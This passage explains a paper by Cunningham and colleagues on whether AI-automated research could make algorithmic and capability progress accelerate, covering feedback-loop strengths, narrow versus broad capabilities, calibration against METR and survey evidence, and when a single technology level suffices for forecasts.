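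Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Physical or mathematical limits can also end a spurt. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach half of its theoretical speed, engineers can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where researchers can check results with few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where a proper test takes many. A spurt could begin again if AI learned to improve the first algorithm too.

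Training efficiency and inference efficiency can also be linked technologies. A more capable model finds better ways to run models, which lets the laboratory run more AI researchers, who then improve training. This loop adds to the direct one, in which more capable models improve training themselves, so it could make progress accelerate even when the direct loop alone would not.

The available evidence suggests that one of the model's links, from AI labour to training efficiency, is weak. METR researchers measured how much people and AI agents sped up the training of a small language model for a given amount of money. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If additional AI labour soon stops helping training research, inference efficiency could accelerate while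 training efficiency does not.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI capability as a step between algorithms and research, so the strength of their feedback loop is the product of its links. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly addition to algorithms by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Adding a direct feedback of 0.3 from existing algorithms to the discovery of new ones brings the total to 0.9, and progress slows. If the second link were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

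Adding capability this way lets a link weaken as AI improves, but it does not add a second technology, because capability follows immediately from algorithms and training compute.

The two-part version separates narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithmic progress can accelerate without broad capability accelerating. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 9, then in less than 7, but these doublings raise broad capability by 8%, 4% and 2%. Broad capability then improves by about 0.7% a month during the first doubling, 0.4% during the second and 0.3% during the third.

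Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect this acceleration to extend beyond AI research to other subjects in which a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Models might lack the data they need to learn messier work. But progress could spread from narrow to broad capabilities. For example, a system that optimizes benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

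A takeoff forecast based on a single technology level, A, can correctly predict an explosion in algorithmic efficiency and still be a poor guide to medicine, construction, or even the judgement that AI researchers need for their largest discoveries.

### From 15% to 9% per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research by 15%. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which gives returns to research of one. They also estimate that tripling effective compute adds about 7 points to a model's score. Those 7 points must therefore be enough to triple research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

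Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate of the actual gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the engineers probably overestimated, and faster engineering does not speed up research in proportion, since research also needs compute for experiments.

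The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The figure of 7 points per tripling comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so it applies to better algorithms only if algorithmic gains do not depend on scale.

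In a later note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, say the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also loses much of the models' detail. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity of research effort. They acknowledge that this assumes all three interact with existing algorithms in the same way. The assumption lets them use the historical record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. METR's comparison of people and agents is evidence against the assumption, because the agents ran out of useful improvements after much less spending. If that pattern persists, the returns to AI research are lower than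 the human record suggests.

### When one technology level is enough

A single A can describe several technologies exactly if they grow in step. In the example with software and chips, let chips always grow 1.1 times as fast as software. A_C is then proportional to A_S^1.1, and substituting this into the software equation gives

dA_S/dt ∝ A_S^(0.5 + 0.55) = A_S^1.05

which has the form of Jones's closed loop. The two technologies also tend towards this ratio of growth rates by themselves. If the ratio is slightly off, the gap roughly halves each time software doubles. A forecaster who knows only the software equation loses nothing by ignoring chips, provided that nothing disturbs the proportion.

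A single number for the technology level also works when one component dominates, but with weak links that dominance does not last. Suppose one algorithm accounts for 95% of a model's cost and another for 5%. After a tenfold improvement in the first, the second makes up about a third of the remaining cost, so its rate of progress starts to matter.

The benefit of better algorithms can similarly depend on training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which, past a certain point, better algorithms don't help without more training compute. But they suggest that laboratories may have found methods suited to large training runs because their runs were growing, and that researchers with fixed compute might instead develop methods for smaller ones.

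Using a single A is riskiest when one technology changes suddenly, as software would if its research were automated. If software research in the example became ten times as productive overnight while chip research continued as before, software growth would jump tenfold. Chips could not keep up, so software growth would then fall for almost six doublings, to about four times its original rate, before rising again. By then, chips would be improving nearly four times as fast as before the jump.

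A forecaster who fitted a single equation to the years before the jump would expect software growth to keep rising from its new level. After six doublings, the forecast would be about three times too high. Someone who fitted the equation to the six doublings after the jump would wrongly conclude that β exceeds λ and that progress will fade out, when the acceleration is about to resume.
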